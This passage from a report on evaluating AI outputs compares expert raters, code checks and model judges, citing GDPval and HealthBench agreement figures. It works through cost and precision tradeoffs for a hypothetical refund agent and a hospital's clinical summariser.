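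Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model would take about 2,000 hours of expert time if the experts made each comparison separately. The researchers used experts because the work was hard to score automatically and because experts also considered style, layout and relevance.

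They also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other doesn't, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the grader's agreement with experts is only about three-quarters of the agreement between two experts.

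The grader agreed with experts most often on work by weak models, partly because that work usually loses and the verdict is easy to predict. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which were closely related to the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, for example because the grader had no internet access and could run only Python programs. They offer the grader as a cheaper option but still recommend experts.

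Others have since used GDPval with model judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three inexpensive judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, its true agreement rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The 72% figure also isn't evidence that this judge is better than OpenAI's grader, because it counts ties as wins.

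For HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health, OpenAI had physicians write the rubrics and GPT-4.1 apply them. The physicians' work comes mostly at the start, so scoring another model takes no more of their time. GDPval, by contrast, needs a new round of expert comparisons for each additional model.

*MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, on OpenAI's set of 29,511 judgments about whether a response met a criterion. Two to five physicians had labelled each one. The researchers used macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a rater identifies met and unmet criteria. The judge scored 0.698 against individual physicians' labels, and physicians scored 0.672 against each other's. This comparison measures both against individual raters, so unlike the one in the empathy study, it doesn't favour the judge.

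Even so, the judge's scores were not interchangeable with GPT-4.1's. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published results for the same model on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on a part that uses criteria physicians had agreed on. Differences in how the two teams generated the answers may explain some of these gaps. Because Gemma's scores were higher in some cases and lower in others, no single correction can remove the gaps, and *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has scored them.

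The HealthBench approach works when experts can list in advance what a good answer needs. It can't reward or penalise anything missing from the rubric, though an expert comparing two finished reports might notice it.

### A refund agent with a million conversations a month

Suppose the shop's agent now handles a million refund requests a month and may refund up to $100 by itself. Human ratings cost $5 and judge verdicts $0.01, as before. The shop could choose a method for each criterion:

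| Criterion | Method | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity verified, amount within the rules | Code, before every payment | Goodwill refunds that no rule describes |
| Reply states the correct amount | Code, on every reply | Wording that the program can't parse, so a judge has to extract the amount |
| Explanation follows the returns policy | Judge with the policy and records, on a sample | Advice that could cause lasting harm, so a judge checks it before sending |
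| Reply doesn't brush the customer off | Judge on a sample, people on part of it | A judge that fails validation, so people rate alone |
| Request isn't fraudulent | Code and the $100 limit | A higher limit, so people review suspicious cases |

The shop should require every payment check to pass, because a warm reply can't make up for paying the wrong person. Anthropic also describes weighted scores, where strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Weighting is better suited to qualities such as clarity and warmth.

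For tone and policy, the shop only needs to know how well the agent does overall. Having the model judge score all million conversations would cost $10,000 a month, while a random sample of 5,000 costs $50. Two employees who each read 50 replies a week can rate 400 a month, for $2,000. If 90% of replies are good, those ratings alone measure that share to within 2.9 percentage points. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and the shop draws the 400 proportionally from the replies the judge passed and failed, the margin falls to about 2.4 points. That improvement is worth the $50, though most of the precision still comes from the human ratings.

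Fraud needs a separate calculation. Suppose 0.1% of requests are fraudulent, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 50,850 requests a month, of which only 900 would be fraudulent. Having people read them all would cost about $254,000, or $283 for each fraud they stopped. That isn't worthwhile, because the agent can't refund more than $100. If the shop raised the limit to $500, human review would be worthwhile for flagged requests above about $283, assuming that the judge's error rates and the share of fraud are the same for large refunds.

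Before each release, the shop also needs a set of test conversations. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough to find large faults early in development but not to approve an agent at this volume. Even if 50 tasks were a random sample and the agent passed them all, it could still fail on up to 6% of requests, or about 60,000 a month.

The shop should also run each task several times, which code-based grading makes affordable. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

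If the shop had only 1,000 requests a month, it might not need the judge, since its employees could read 400 of them. It would still need code for the payments, because a wrong payment is just as hard to recover at a low volume.

### A clinical summariser with two clinicians

Suppose a hospital uses a model to write 200 summaries of patients' records a week. Two clinicians can each spare an hour a week to evaluate them. If checking a summary takes about 10 minutes, as in the study that *Artificial Authority* describes, they can check 12 summaries a week between them, or six if both check each one.

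| Criterion | Method | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, doses, allergies and test results match the record | Code, on every summary | Records that exist only as free text, so a judge has to extract the values |
| The record supports every other statement | Judge with the full record, on every summary | A judge that misses errors planted in test summaries |
| No important fact is missing | Judge with the clinicians' checklist, plus clinicians on a random sample | Patients too varied for a checklist, so clinicians check alone |
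| The emphasis won't lead to a harmful decision | Clinicians, on the same random sample | More clinicians, who could test whether a judge can help |
| The text is easy to read | Judge, or other hospital staff | A wish to save money, since this matters least |

For the second criterion, the hospital can use a method that NIST (2026) presents for testing AI agents. An automated tool splits an output into individual claims, and a model judge compares each claim with the source it cites. The hospital should still check numbers with code where it can, because Ghafouri's judges caught only 35% of misreported results.

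Missing facts are harder to catch because checking the statements in a summary can't reveal what it left out. The clinicians should therefore spend the first few weeks writing a checklist, much as physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench. It might require every summary to mention blood thinners and any outstanding test results. The judge can then apply the checklist to all 200 summaries a week, which is more than the clinicians could check themselves.

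Both clinicians should then read the same 30 summaries, which takes five weeks, to see whether they agree well enough to act as a standard. They can't run the usual alternative annotator test because it needs at least three people. If the hospital could borrow a third clinician and free all three for about eight hours, they could rate the 50 summaries that the test often needs when the annotators are experts.

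Google suggests saving experts' time by having a model label the outputs first and the experts correct its labels. The hospital shouldn't do this for the summaries it uses to validate the judge. Tired clinicians may accept a plausible label without checking it, and the judge would then appear to agree with them more than it does.

After that, the clinicians should review randomly chosen summaries instead of the judge's warnings. If four summaries a week contain a serious error, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 13 a week. Reading those would take more than the clinicians' two hours, leaving no time to look for errors the judge misses. The treating doctor could handle each warning instead, if the judge shows the doubtful statement beside the relevant part of the record.

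At 12 a week, the clinicians need 25 weeks to read 300 random summaries. If they find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. If the hospital changes the summarising model, the count starts again. The hospital therefore can't use this evaluation to justify relying on summaries no doctor has checked, and it should treat the summaries as drafts for at least the first six months. In one full day, the two clinicians could do 96 readings, as many as they do in eight ordinary weeks.

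The hospital can test a new judge on summaries the clinicians have already rated, so the change takes none of their time. But the hospital should avoid comparing the new judge's scores with last year's, because the HealthBench results show that two judges can differ by several points in either direction.

### Questions the frameworks leave open

No framework gives a well-supported answer to how many human ratings are enough. Google's 30 to 50 labels are a practical starting point, and Commey describes the 100 test examples as a lower bound for early systems. Anthropic and NAAIMES give no number for human ratings. With 50 random ratings, a team can measure a pass rate of 90% only to within about eight points, which might be precise enough for a first prototype but not for choosing between two good models. The team has to set the number by the precision it needs, as the shop did, or by the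 time its experts have, as the hospital did.

The frameworks don't specify how closely a judge must agree with people either. Google's kappa of 0.61 applies to agreement between the experts, and Google leaves most of the judge's targets to the team. OpenAI compared its GDPval grader's agreement with experts to the agreement between experts, which at least accounts for the difficulty of the task. But a judge can match experts as well as they match each other and still give misleading scores, as the judge in the study of business decisions did.

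The advice on disagreement between experts is also incomplete. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Google tells teams to revise the rubric until their experts agree. Both approaches work when the experts disagree because the instructions are vague. But when customers want different things, a stricter rubric may only make the raters follow one preference, and dropping the disputed cases makes the test less like real use.

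The frameworks also set no schedule for rechecking a judge. Google recommends rechecking after a change to the judge's model or a major change to the application. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. Neither approach would reliably catch a gradual change in what customers ask or which patients the hospital treats. The shop's monthly ratings and the hospital's weekly readings would help catch such a change if both keep choosing cases at random.
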